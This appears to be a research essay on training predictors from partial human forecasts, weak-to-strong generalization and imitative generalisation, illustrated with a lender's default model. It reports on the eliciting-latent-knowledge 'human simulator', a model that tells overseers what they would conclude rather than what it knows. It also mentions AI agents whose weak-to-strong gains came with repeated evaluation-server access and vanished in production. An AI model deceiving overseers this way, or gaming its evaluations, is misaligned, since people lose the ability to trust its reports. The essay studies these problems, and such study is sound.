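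Levy argues for training on market prices rather than outcomes, and attributes the weaker results of earlier outcome-based training mainly to noise in the outcomes. Levy also trained on resolved questions, which worked less well than training on market prices, but the labels weren't the only difference between the runs. The model trained on outcomes consulted old versions of Wikipedia articles, while the model trained on prices received summaries of current news. Those summaries couldn't reveal an outcome, because the questions were still open, but they could have quoted the market's odds. Chance also affected Levy's arithmetic test with random outcomes, where one run came closer to training on exact answers and another to training on format alone.

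None of these experiments compares a model trained on crowd forecasts with an otherwise identical model trained on outcomes, scoring both on new outcomes. The results do show that a few thousand outcomes can improve a model's calibration, and that a good market's forecasts are still much more accurate than those of a model without access to them. But traders face no 40-page limit, so the market result is weak evidence about labels from people who read only part of the input.

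### When outcomes are missing or misleading

If one company in 1,000 defaults, 10,000 matured loans contain only about ten defaults. Annotators can forecast any number of rare cases, although their forecasts may be wrong in ways that only outcomes would reveal.

A lender also never learns whether the companies it turned down would have repaid. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes this selective labels problem as outcomes going unobserved because of past human decisions. Suppose half of the companies with a warning in their filing have a good explanation for it, which their managers give over the phone. These companies default 46% of the time and the other half 90%, for an average of 68%. If loan officers lend only to the companies with a good explanation, the recorded default rate for companies with warnings is 46%. A model trained on those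 records would predict 46% for every applicant with a warning, although 68% of such applicants would default.

In this case forecasts can be better labels than recorded outcomes. If the officers wrote down a calibrated forecast for every applicant, including those they rejected, a model trained on the forecasts would return the correct average of 68%. The lender would have to collect the forecasts before deciding on the loans, because officers who know an applicant was rejected may adjust their forecast to justify the decision.

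Recorded outcomes and forecasts can also fill each other's gaps when loan officers make decisions after reading only part of the input. If officers read only chapters 1 to 5 and reject every company with a warning there, the lender has the officers' forecasts for those companies but no outcomes. It does have outcomes for companies with a warning only in chapters 6 to 20, because nobody noticed those warnings in time to reject the loans. Together, the two sets of labels cover warnings in every chapter.

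Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor measure. Reported knee pain depends partly on stress and other circumstances outside the knee. In the tribunal data, a settlement that pays the claimant well is recorded as a loss. In the lender's data, a company that defaults but later repays 95% of its debt has the same label as one that repays nothing. Predictions can also change the outcome, for example if a high forecast of default leads the lender to charge more interest, which pushes the company into default.

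### What people know that the input leaves out

The officers' phone calls are an example of information that no model can find in the filing. Alur and colleagues propose a way to test whether human forecasts contain something that a given class of models can't extract. They divide cases into groups within which no model in the class can predict the outcome any better than a constant. More exactly, within a group S,

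|Cov(f(X), y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every model f in the class, where α is a small tolerance. If human forecasts still vary with the outcome inside such a group, they add something. The developer can then fit a simple line within each group that predicts the outcome from the human forecast. Apart from an error of up to 2α, the resulting squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

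4 × Cov(y, q)²

The factor of 4 appears because a straight-line fit reduces squared error by Cov(y, q)²/Var(q), and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. The guaranteed improvement can be much smaller than the actual one. In the loan example, a model that reads only the filing cannot distinguish between companies with a warning, but the officer forecasts 46% or 90% depending on the phone call. Using those forecasts lowers the Brier score for these companies by 0.049, from 0.218 to 0.169, while the guaranteed improvement is only 0.009.

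Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. The algorithms had learned to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, among other conditions. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. For 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The three radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have one, but they also missed 7% to 27% of the real cases. By a standard measure, each radiologist's answers in this group correlated better with the correct answers than any algorithm's did.

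These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they were reading the same input better, not adding information it lacked. The correct answer was a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers. A second experiment avoids both problems. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. The algorithm received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human participants. But among photographs that received similar forecasts from the algorithm, the human guesses were correlated with the real result.

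A model trained on human forecasts learns only the officers' average forecast for companies with warnings, so training doesn't give it this extra knowledge. To use what an officer knows about a particular company, the lender has to ask for her forecast when it needs a prediction and add that forecast to the model's inputs.

### Combining many forecasts with a few outcomes

How many outcomes it takes to improve on forecasts depends on how wrong the forecasts are. Take a group of similar cases with true probability P, and suppose the average forecast for the group is off by b. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of P(1 − P)/n, while the forecasts' squared error stays at b² however many there are. The two are equal when

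n = P(1 − P) / b²

With random views, the average forecast for filings with a warning is 0.296, while the true rate is 0.68. The formula gives n = 1.5, so two recorded outcomes are a better guide to the true rate than any number of forecasts. For a market on questions with a true probability of 50%, n is 100 if the market is off by five percentage points and 625 if it is off by two.

Combining the forecasts with recorded outcomes can do better than using either alone. The best weight for the forecasts is V/(V + b²), where V is P(1 − P)/n, and the outcomes get the rest. With 25 outcomes and a market that is off by five points (b = 0.05), the forecasts get a weight of 80%, and the expected squared error falls from 0.0025 with forecasts alone to 0.0020. In practice the developer has to estimate b and know which cases belong together.

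Partial readers' forecasts can help with that grouping. The network can learn from them that a warning matters, and a small number of outcomes can correct the probabilities, as when the lender recalibrates a model trained on random views. Outcomes can also reveal a blind spot. Suppose annotators read only chapters 1 to 5, and the lender has 100 matured loans to companies with no warning there. About 20 have a warning in a later chapter, and about 14 of them default, compared with about 3 of the other 80. The difference in default rates is roughly six standard errors. But this assumes that the model already recognises a warning in chapter 12 as a warning. A network that has to find the relevant feature among thousands would need many more loans.

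Lee and colleagues suggest several ways to train on both market forecasts and outcomes. The developer can set the label somewhere between the two, or add a term to the loss that penalises distance from the market's forecast, with less weight for markets with few participants. The developer can also give the model the market's forecast as an input. Training on outcomes then teaches the model when to depart from that forecast, but the model then needs a market forecast for every new question.

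Pierson and colleagues used a similar mixture to predict knee pain. Their network predicted both the patient's pain and 19 features that radiologists had graded, and the loss was the squared error for pain plus a weighted sum of the squared errors for those features. The pain scores were the target, and the grades helped guide the network towards medically meaningful features. Christiano discussed the general problem in a 2016 note on learning from side information, meaning data that help a model learn its target but are not the target themselves.

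Another method uses the cases that have both a forecast and an outcome to fit a first model, which predicts the outcome from the input and the forecast together. The developer uses this model to estimate outcomes for the cases that have only a forecast, then trains a second model to predict the real and estimated outcomes from the input alone. This works best when the forecasters know something that isn't in the input, such as what a manager said on the phone. An annotator who read five chapters of a filing adds nothing to what a good model can find in all 20, so her forecast would improve the estimates only while the first model is still bad at reading filings.

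Published tests show that it is hard to improve on a good crowd, even with a model that can use both the market price and recorded outcomes. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained models on trading histories from 84 resolved markets and tested them on 18 others. The latest market price scored clearly better than the models on both log loss and Brier score. Afifi and colleagues had 2,113 training questions, and none of their models reliably beat the market price, even when the models could look it up. Those questions covered politics, finance, weather and technology, so few of them would have had the 100 close matches that the formula requires for a market that is off by five points.

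## How much of the model's own knowledge survives fine-tuning

A predictor may have learned in pretraining that 68% of companies with a warning in their filing default. Annotators with random views forecast an average default probability of only 29.6% for these companies. Fine-tuning on their forecasts could get the predictor to use what it learned by showing it what the lender wants predicted, or it could replace the accurate 68% with the annotators' 29.6%.

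Suppose pretraining counts as much as 50 labels at 0.68. After n forecasts for filings with a warning, the model returns

(50 × 0.68 + n × 0.296) / (50 + n)

This is 0.488 after 50 forecasts, 0.33 after 500 and 0.30 after 5,000.

The calculation leaves out much of what happens in a real network. The output also depends on the size of each training step, the number of passes through the data and when the developer stops, so pretraining isn't equivalent to a fixed number of labels. Training on a forecast for one filing also changes the output for others. The first few forecasts may even improve the model if it has learned a lot about defaults but nothing has yet specified which event to predict. And a network whose output has fallen to 0.30 may still contain the information behind the 68%, which another method could recover.

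### Replacing the annotator with a small model

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question with small language models in place of human annotators. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on true answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

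PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the copy trained on true answers 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its labeller and 1 if it does as well as the copy trained on true answers. When a student does better than its labeller, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization.

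The models, all from the GPT-4 family, differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions about topics such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labellers but could recover more than 40% when labeller and student were similar in size. Results were weakest for predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

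Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly worsened the results of smaller students. Those questions had definite answers, so a lender should be more careful with this loss. A model that correctly gives a company a 68% chance of default shouldn't become more confident.

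For the chatbot replies, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The lender could similarly continue training its model on unlabelled filings before fine-tuning it on any forecasts.

The language models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues also used image models that had never seen category labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs to train a simple classifier built on one of these stronger models. The student reached 64.2% accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 41.5% of the performance gap (PGR).

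### Why PGR doesn't measure prior knowledge

A student can have a positive PGR without using any knowledge from pretraining. In the filing example with random views, the annotators' log loss is 0.669 bits, the student's is 0.607 and the ideal forecast's is 0.408. The student recovers 0.062 bits of the 0.261-bit gap, a PGR of about 24%. The example assumes no prior knowledge, so the whole gain comes from averaging over annotators who read different chapters.

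PGR also depends on how the developer measures performance. By Brier score, the same model recovers 20% of the gap. If the lender only needs a ranking of companies from safest to riskiest, the model recovers 100%, because it ranks them exactly as the ideal forecast does. If the lender counts every forecast above 50% as a prediction of default, the ideal forecast is right for 89% of companies and the annotators for 82.25%. The model is right for 80%, because it never predicts a default, so its PGR is −33%.

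To find out how much of a fine-tuned predictor's knowledge came from pretraining, a developer could train a network that hasn't been pretrained on the same forecasts, or test the pretrained predictor before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tested their models on seven of the language tasks by putting five examples with true answers in the prompt. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well for the largest models as fine-tuning on true answers, so fine-tuning mostly elicited knowledge those models already had. Five examples with the small model's labels worked less well, so flawed labels can also make a model less accurate when its weights don't change.

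### Overwriting and early stopping

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its labels should copy the labeller perfectly, with a PGR of zero. (Random views are an exception, because the model can't predict which chapters an annotator opened.) Their students had limited data, but many still began to copy the labeller's errors during the first pass through it. When the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the pass was over.

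Stopping training when the students were most accurate would have prevented some of this. On the language questions, their PGR at that point was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. But finding that point requires true answers, and when Burns and colleagues used the labeller's own labels instead, they gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

The lender has the same difficulty, because the held-back forecasts have the same blind spots as the ones used for training. The model's error on them therefore keeps falling while it learns to ignore chapter 12. The default rates of a few hundred matured loans would be a better guide to when to stop training.

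Larger students copied their labellers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of other pretrained models may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from few examples. People's errors may be easier to fit, because language models are trained on large amounts of human writing.

A student whose answers get worse may still have the underlying knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A probe trained with true answers on the original pretrained model was right 72% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on the small model's labels before training the probe the same way, compared with 82% for fine-tuning directly on true answers. The flawed labels had made the correct answers easier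 to find inside the network. After fine-tuning on forecasts, the lender could therefore use its matured loans to train a probe, which may recover information that the model's own output leaves out.

### Labels that are easy to copy

How much a student improves on its labeller depends on whether it can predict the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, representing each question as a long list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The students used the whole list, but the labellers used only the first part of it, so they always saw the same part of the input, as with fixed views. The students hardly improved on their labellers, and agreed with them more often than the labellers were right, which means they copied some of the labellers' mistakes.

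For comparison, Burns and colleagues produced labels that were just as inaccurate but whose errors were random. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. The researchers also took a labeller that used only the first 300 numbers and added random errors to its labels. The student trained on them was roughly as accurate as the labeller had been before they added the errors. It had averaged out the random errors but kept those caused by the numbers the labeller hadn't used.

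In another test, the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, and the student models learned these errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. Annotators who read a fixed number of chapters also make most of their mistakes on long filings.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt, depending on the small model's label, and then asked the student for its own opinion. The student could match that label simply by repeating a word from the prompt.

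| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain fine-tuning, the students learned to repeat the label, and their own knowledge had almost no effect on their answers. The confidence loss still improved results somewhat on several tasks, but hardly at all on average. The small model's labels were no less accurate than before, so the difference came from how easy they were to copy.

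Real inputs can contain similar clues. If a filing in the training data includes an analyst's highlights, notes or recommendation, the model can use them to predict her forecast without assessing the company. The lender can easily remove such material, but it's harder to remove the annotators' reading habits, which the model can learn from the forecasts. The test doesn't show whether a model would infer a person's opinion when nothing in the prompt states it.

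### The human simulator

A human simulator is a model that reports the annotator's opinion in place of its own. The idea comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People look at the camera footage and label whether the diamond is still there. If a thief has tampered with the camera so that the footage still shows a diamond, people say yes, while the system may know the diamond is gone. A model trained on their labels could learn either to report whether the diamond is there or to report what people would conclude from the footage. Both rules give the same answers whenever people are right.

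Christiano argues that predicting people's answers may be a simpler rule than answering truthfully. To answer truthfully, the model has to translate its internal picture of the world into the terms of the question, which may get more complicated as the picture does. A description of how people reach conclusions from footage doesn't have to grow with it, and a model trained on human writing may already contain much of that description. But a human simulator has to go through the evidence a second time as a person would, while a truthful model can use what it has already worked out. Training that favours short computations might therefore favour truthful answers, though the 2021 report contains no version of this idea that works in every case.

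The lender's position is worse than in the vault example because the annotators' forecasts are already wrong in the training data. With random views, a model that returns the annotators' average forecasts (0.296 and 0.168) has an average training loss of 0.49, while one that returns the true default rates (0.68 and 0.04) has a loss of 0.66. Training therefore pushes the model away from the truthful rule, even if that rule is simpler. Christiano's background text is partly meant to avoid this by giving annotators enough information to make good forecasts.

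In this example, though, imitation takes very little extra work. The annotators' average forecast equals the true probability moved four fifths of the way towards the base rate of 20%:

f = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × P(y = 1 | x)

A pretrained predictor can keep everything it knows about companies and learn only to shrink its forecasts in this way. The lender can undo that shrinkage by recalibrating. Imitating annotators with fixed views also requires only a simple rule, to ignore everything after chapter 5. Recalibration can't undo that, so the lender would have to look for the missing knowledge inside the network.

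### When theory predicts that the labeller sets the limit

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, show mathematically why plain fine-tuning may not escape a biased labeller. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and each concept has its own linear rule for answering. The labeller uses the right concept but gets the rule partly wrong. Fine-tuning then finds a compromise between the labels and the pretrained model, where a number η measures the pull of the pretrained model. The expected squared error is at least

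[1/(1 + η)]² × B₁ + [η/(1 + η)]² × B₂

where B₁ is the squared bias of the labeller and B₂ that of the pretrained model. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) If both are biased, no choice of η removes the error.

The 50-label calculation has the same form, with η = 50/n and an unbiased pretrained model. After 50 forecasts, η is 1, and half of the annotators' error of 0.384 remains. The limit doesn't apply when the errors in the labels are purely random. The student can then reach the right answer with no weight on the pretrained model (η = 0), though it needs more labels than it would with clean ones.

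An earlier version of the paper, *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), describes how biased labels affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. To make it talk like a pirate, the researchers trained it on pirate-style answers from a smaller model, Falcon-7B. Many of those answers were factually wrong. GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to questions that test for common misconceptions, and the average grade for content fell from 8.81 out of 10 to 4.41 after this training.

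Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before fine-tuning. They put some of Falcon's answers in the prompt as examples and had the original GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the training questions again. It picked up the style of the examples but mostly used its own facts, and fine-tuning on these new answers gave a content grade of 8.66. The method works best when what the model should learn from an answer is separate from what the labeller gets wrong. A forecast is a single number, so a model shown ten low forecasts in its prompt may infer that the lender wants low numbers. *A statistical framework* notes that its model doesn't cover objective tasks. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) later proves, under similar assumptions, that refinement also leaves an error that more data can't remove.

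### When theory predicts that the student does better

The opposite results assume errors that the student can't reproduce. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) measures the student's gain by its misfit, the average squared difference between its outputs and its labels. The result is for squared loss and requires that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any mixture of them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy.

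In the filing example with random views, the annotators' forecasts have an average squared distance of 0.0614 from the ideal forecast, and the model's outputs have 0.0492. The difference, 0.0123, equals the misfit between the model and its labels. The model is more accurate than the annotators because it doesn't fit the variation that comes from who happened to open which chapter. With fixed views, the model fits the forecasts perfectly, so both the misfit and the gain in accuracy are zero.

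The lender can calculate the misfit without any outcomes, but a large misfit isn't always good news. A model that can't read tables will also fail to fit forecasts that analysts based on tables. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, take this into account for students that learn a linear function of fixed features under squared loss:

gain = (labeller's error that the student can't represent) − (part of the truth that the student can't represent)

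Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the labels and the trained student are all identical. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its labeller's, and in the other it is 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, but a limited number of true answers can. They also show that the most accurate labeller isn't always the best one to learn from. A lender might get a better model from annotators who read random chapters than from slightly more accurate ones who all skip the same pages.

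Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a labeller that marks film reviews as positive or negative by counting only the words "incredible" and "horrible", and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student model that also worked with individual words could copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on a pretrained language model's representation of each review, leaving the language model unchanged.

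In one of the clearest cases of a model learning more than its labeller could see, a student model learned from a labeller that read only part of each review. Among labelled reviews that were really negative, the labeller was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. Among those that were really positive, the labeller was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The student also classified reviews that had no label, with error rates of 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

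Lang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similarity between reviews. If a wrongly labelled review has many close neighbours with correct labels, such as paraphrases that use the other word, a student that treats neighbours alike can't fit the wrong label without making mistakes on the neighbours. Whether this applies to the lender's model depends on how it represents filings. If its internal summary records the presence of a warning but little about its location, the model will give similar forecasts for a filing with a warning in chapter 12 and one with the same warning in chapter 3. However, fine-tuning the whole network on enough labels could teach the model to use the warning's position.

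The theorem also assumes that the labels are wrong less than half the time within each true class. Annotators who read five of 20 chapters miss 75% of the warnings, so their yes-or-no labels fail this condition, whether their views are fixed or random. Labels from random views can still be useful because they preserve the ranking of the companies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

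Other theories attribute the loss to information that only the student has. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) relate the student's shortfall to the part of the true answer that the labeller can't learn but the student could. For fixed views, this is everything that chapters 6 to 20 reveal about default. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes much of the student's gain over the labeller to overlap cases, which contain both a pattern that the labeller recognises and one that only the student can use. Suppose a company describes its loan trouble plainly in chapter 3 and in technical language in chapter 12. An annotator who reads chapter 3 gives a high forecast, and the model can learn to connect the technical language with high forecasts. But companies that mention the trouble only in chapter 12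 get low forecasts, and if there are many of them, the model learns to connect the technical language with low forecasts instead.

### Experiments with human labels

Most of this evidence comes from models that label data for other models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with labels that a model produced for itself, without any answers from people. The method starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time. The goal is a set in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict each other.

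In one task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right 60% of the time on the test posts, and their labels for 48 training examples were 53.8% correct. Llama models were right 80% of the time whether they used true labels or their own, and they did clearly worse with the human labels. The models could therefore do the task, but the human labels did not bring out that ability. On a second task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, fine-tuning on the model's own labels again worked better than fine-tuning on labels from crowd workers.

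The people in the gender task could read the whole text, so they lacked skill, not information. So few of their labels were correct that a model also had little to learn from them. The experiment shows that a model's knowledge can go unused when labels are poor, but not how a model would respond to forecasts from competent analysts who had read only part of a filing.

A further test showed why human labels can still be necessary. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better poem in each pair. Without labels, it did no better than guessing, because nothing it had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun. A pretrained predictor has probably learned what financial trouble looks like, but it can't infer from that alone how often the lender's borrowers default, so labels that agree with one another could still all be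 too high.

Such results suggest using human labels only where the model needs them. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to identify questions that the strong model can probably answer, and used the model's own answers as labels for those. Their method did better than the methods they compared it with on three benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of labeller and student on 15 tasks, and attributes the students' gains to complementary knowledge. A student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% with a labeller that is right 70% of the time, because each has knowledge the other lacks. An analyst and a language model could complement each other too, as long as training doesn't erase the knowledge that only the model has.

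*Trust Functions* (2026) instead removes labels that are likely to be wrong. It uses the internal activations of the model that produced each label to predict whether the label is correct. A lender has no such activations for a human forecaster, but it could record which chapters she read. If the pretrained predictor finds a warning in a chapter she didn't open, the lender can leave her forecast out of the training set. The remaining forecasts would no longer teach the model to ignore warnings in chapter 12. The model would still need to have learned what such warnings mean in pretraining, because these forecasts wouldn't teach it that.

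The highest recent PGR comes from AI agents that searched for training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, using a model with half a billion parameters to label data for one with four billion. Claude agents then worked for a further 800 hours in total and reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, present this as evidence that such research can already be automated. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. The agents could also submit results to an evaluation server throughout the search, and calculating PGR requires true answers. A lender searching for a method this way would need recorded outcomes to score every attempt.

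## Prior-based training with a background text learned from the data

The lender's 100,000 past loans contain evidence of how much a broken loan condition raises the risk of default, but an analyst can't read that many filings. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano proposes a background text, Z, that would condense the lessons of those loans into something she can use. Z might contain a rule about refinancing, some default rates and a list of the loan conditions that matter most.

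Many texts can fit the same past data, so the search for Z also takes into account how plausible people find each one. This makes the proposal a form of prior-based training, in which the choice between hypotheses that fit the data depends on human judgements of plausibility as well as the network's inductive bias. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version that she worked on with Christiano at OpenAI. She calls it imitative generalisation because networks imitate the way people generalise from past cases to new ones.

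### The procedure

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, without looking at the data. A model learns to predict these judgements, written as log Prior(Z).
2. People read a candidate text and one case, x, and forecast the outcome as if everything in the text were true. Another model learns to predict these forecasts, P(y | x, Z).
3. A search looks for the text with the highest score, where the sum covers all past cases and y is the recorded outcome:

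   log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

4. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge those too, and the developer retrains both models.
5. People read the winning text, Z\*, and forecast a random sample of the target cases.
6. A final model learns these forecasts and handles the remaining target cases.

Steps 5 and 6 are the same as in Christiano's second warm-up case, except that people read Z\* instead of the past data. Without the models in the earlier steps, at ten minutes per forecast, people would need almost 17,000 hours to forecast 100,000 past loans with a single candidate text, and the search may try thousands of texts. The models let people supply only enough examples to learn from, and people never have to think about more than one case at a time.

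If the past cases are independent given Z, Bayes' rule implies that the score in step 3 equals the log probability a person would assign to Z after updating correctly on all the past data, plus a constant.

Recorded outcomes affect only the choice of Z. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's essay, wondered whether the forecasting model could bypass the text by storing facts about the past data in its own parameters. Christiano answered that the model would gain nothing from this, because its training rewards it only for predicting what people would say. Suppose airlines default unusually often, but Z doesn't mention this and the annotators don't know it. A model that raised its forecasts for airlines would match its labels less closely. The fact can improve the forecasts only if Z includes it.

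Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked how the scheme differs from training a model to predict outcomes and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would make such an explanation match the reasoning behind the prediction. In imitative generalisation, a text scores well only if people who rely on it forecast well.

People can't easily put a number on how plausible a text is, so Barnes suggests showing them two and asking which is more plausible. Such choices are commonly turned into scores by assuming that people choose the more plausible text with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in log prior. People would then choose the less plausible text about once in 3,000 comparisons if d = 8, and about once in nine million if d = 16, so a few hundred comparisons would look the same in both cases. The size of the difference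 matters because the search weighs it against the evidence from the past cases. To measure it, the developer would need intermediate texts that people find only slightly more or less plausible than each other.

A background text doesn't replace the unread part of an input. Even if Z contained the correct default rates for filings with and without a warning, an annotator who reads five random chapters would still miss three quarters of the warnings.

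Z helps more when people can use it to decide where to look. If every warning were in chapter 12 and annotators read only chapters 1 to 5, they could do no better than forecast 20% for every company. A sentence in Z directing them to chapter 12 would lower their log loss from 0.722 to 0.408 bits per filing. If that sentence lowered the log prior by 40 bits, it would be worth including once the lender had about 130 past loans.

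### Two explanations of a husky

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The annotators know dogs but not every breed's name. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, while some of the huskies in the target photographs stand on grass. A network might learn that a picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

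Suppose the log prior is −4 for the wolf text and −12 for the white-pixel text. Suppose also that there are 500 labelled photographs, and that a person using either text gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. Both texts then score 500 × log 0.9 ≈ −53 for fit, which makes their total scores −57 and −65. The difference of 8 comes entirely from the prior. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, the wolf text is favoured by about 3,000 to 1. Annotators who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

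The result changes if the white-pixel text fits slightly better. White pixels are easier to judge than a likeness to a wolf, so people might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 with the white-pixel text and 0.86 with the wolf text. Each photograph raises the white-pixel text's score by about 0.1 relative to the wolf text's. This cancels the prior after 80 photographs, and after 160 the white-pixel text is ahead by 3,000 to 1. The prior enters the score only once, while the evidence grows with every photograph, so plausibility to humans determines the choice only when the texts fit the past data almost equally well.

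This would be the correct way to update if the photographs were independent. But if the huskies are all on snow because someone photographed them in the same winter, the 80 photographs aren't 80 separate pieces of evidence.

A better text could solve this. Suppose a text with a log prior of −6 describes a husky as a wolf-like dog and adds that the labelled huskies happen to be on snow. If it fits as well as the white-pixel text, it stays ahead of that text by 6, or about 400 to 1, however many photographs there are. It also overtakes the plain wolf text after 20 photographs. With this text, annotators would use the snow in the labelled photographs but wouldn't expect it in the others. But the search has to find such a text. Barnes notes that searching over long texts is hard because texts, unlike network weights, have no gradient that can be used to find small changes that improve the score.

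Sanghyeon Seo, a commenter on Barnes's post, gave an example from forecasting. In past wars, 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15, and the next war will be between 50 and 10. Three explanations fit the past wars perfectly: the larger army wins, an even number of soldiers beats an odd number, or an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent. Only the first predicts a winner in the next war, and people would choose it because the other two are absurd.

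### One explanation or a weighted set

The procedure as described selects a single best text, called the maximum a posteriori estimate, so forecasts can jump when a different text becomes the best. Suppose a person looking at a husky on grass gives a 90% probability of a husky when given the wolf text and 5% when given the white-pixel text. The table compares the forecast from the best text with an average of the forecasts weighted by the probability of each text, when each past photograph favours the white-pixel text by 0.1.

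| Past photographs | Probability of the wolf text | Forecast from the winning text | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 60 | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | tie | 48% |
| 100 | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| 160 | 0.03% | 5% | 5% |

When the number of photographs goes from 79 to 81, the forecast from the winning text falls from 90% to 5%, although the evidence has hardly changed. The weighted average falls gradually.

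Christiano wanted Z to represent the whole range of remaining uncertainty. His example is a text stating that R₀, the average number of people an infected person infects, is uniform between 2 and 3. The prior term then penalizes Z for how far its beliefs depart from what people believed beforehand, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the husky example, the penalty is 8 for adopting the white-pixel text outright, but only about 0.6 for a text that gives the white-pixel text a 12% probability and the wolf text 88%.

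The review essay *notes on learning the prior* finds the proposal ambiguous about whether Z is a single best estimate. Barnes said in an interview that Christiano never meant it to be one, but he also described Z as the set of assumptions that works best on the historical data. The essay adopts the single-estimate reading because it found no other method written down. An annotator could probably work with two weighted explanations, but a text with 50 uncertain true-or-false claims would give her more than a quadrillion combinations, which she could only average over roughly.

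### How much a few pages can hold

Christiano starts with a Z of a few pages. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much information that is. It reports the probabilities that a language model assigned to various instructions for language models. A 30-word instruction had a log probability of −83.3 when the model had already been given the topic, which is about 120 bits, or 4 bits per word. A six-word instruction without any context came to 57 bits, almost 10 per word. At these rates, five pages of 500 words each would hold roughly 10,000 to 25,000 bits.

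A network's weights can hold much more than the five pages. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data. Such data contain no patterns to generalise from, so whatever the models retained was memorised. They estimate that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a one-billion-parameter model can hold 3.6 billion bits, at least 140,000 times as much as the five pages.

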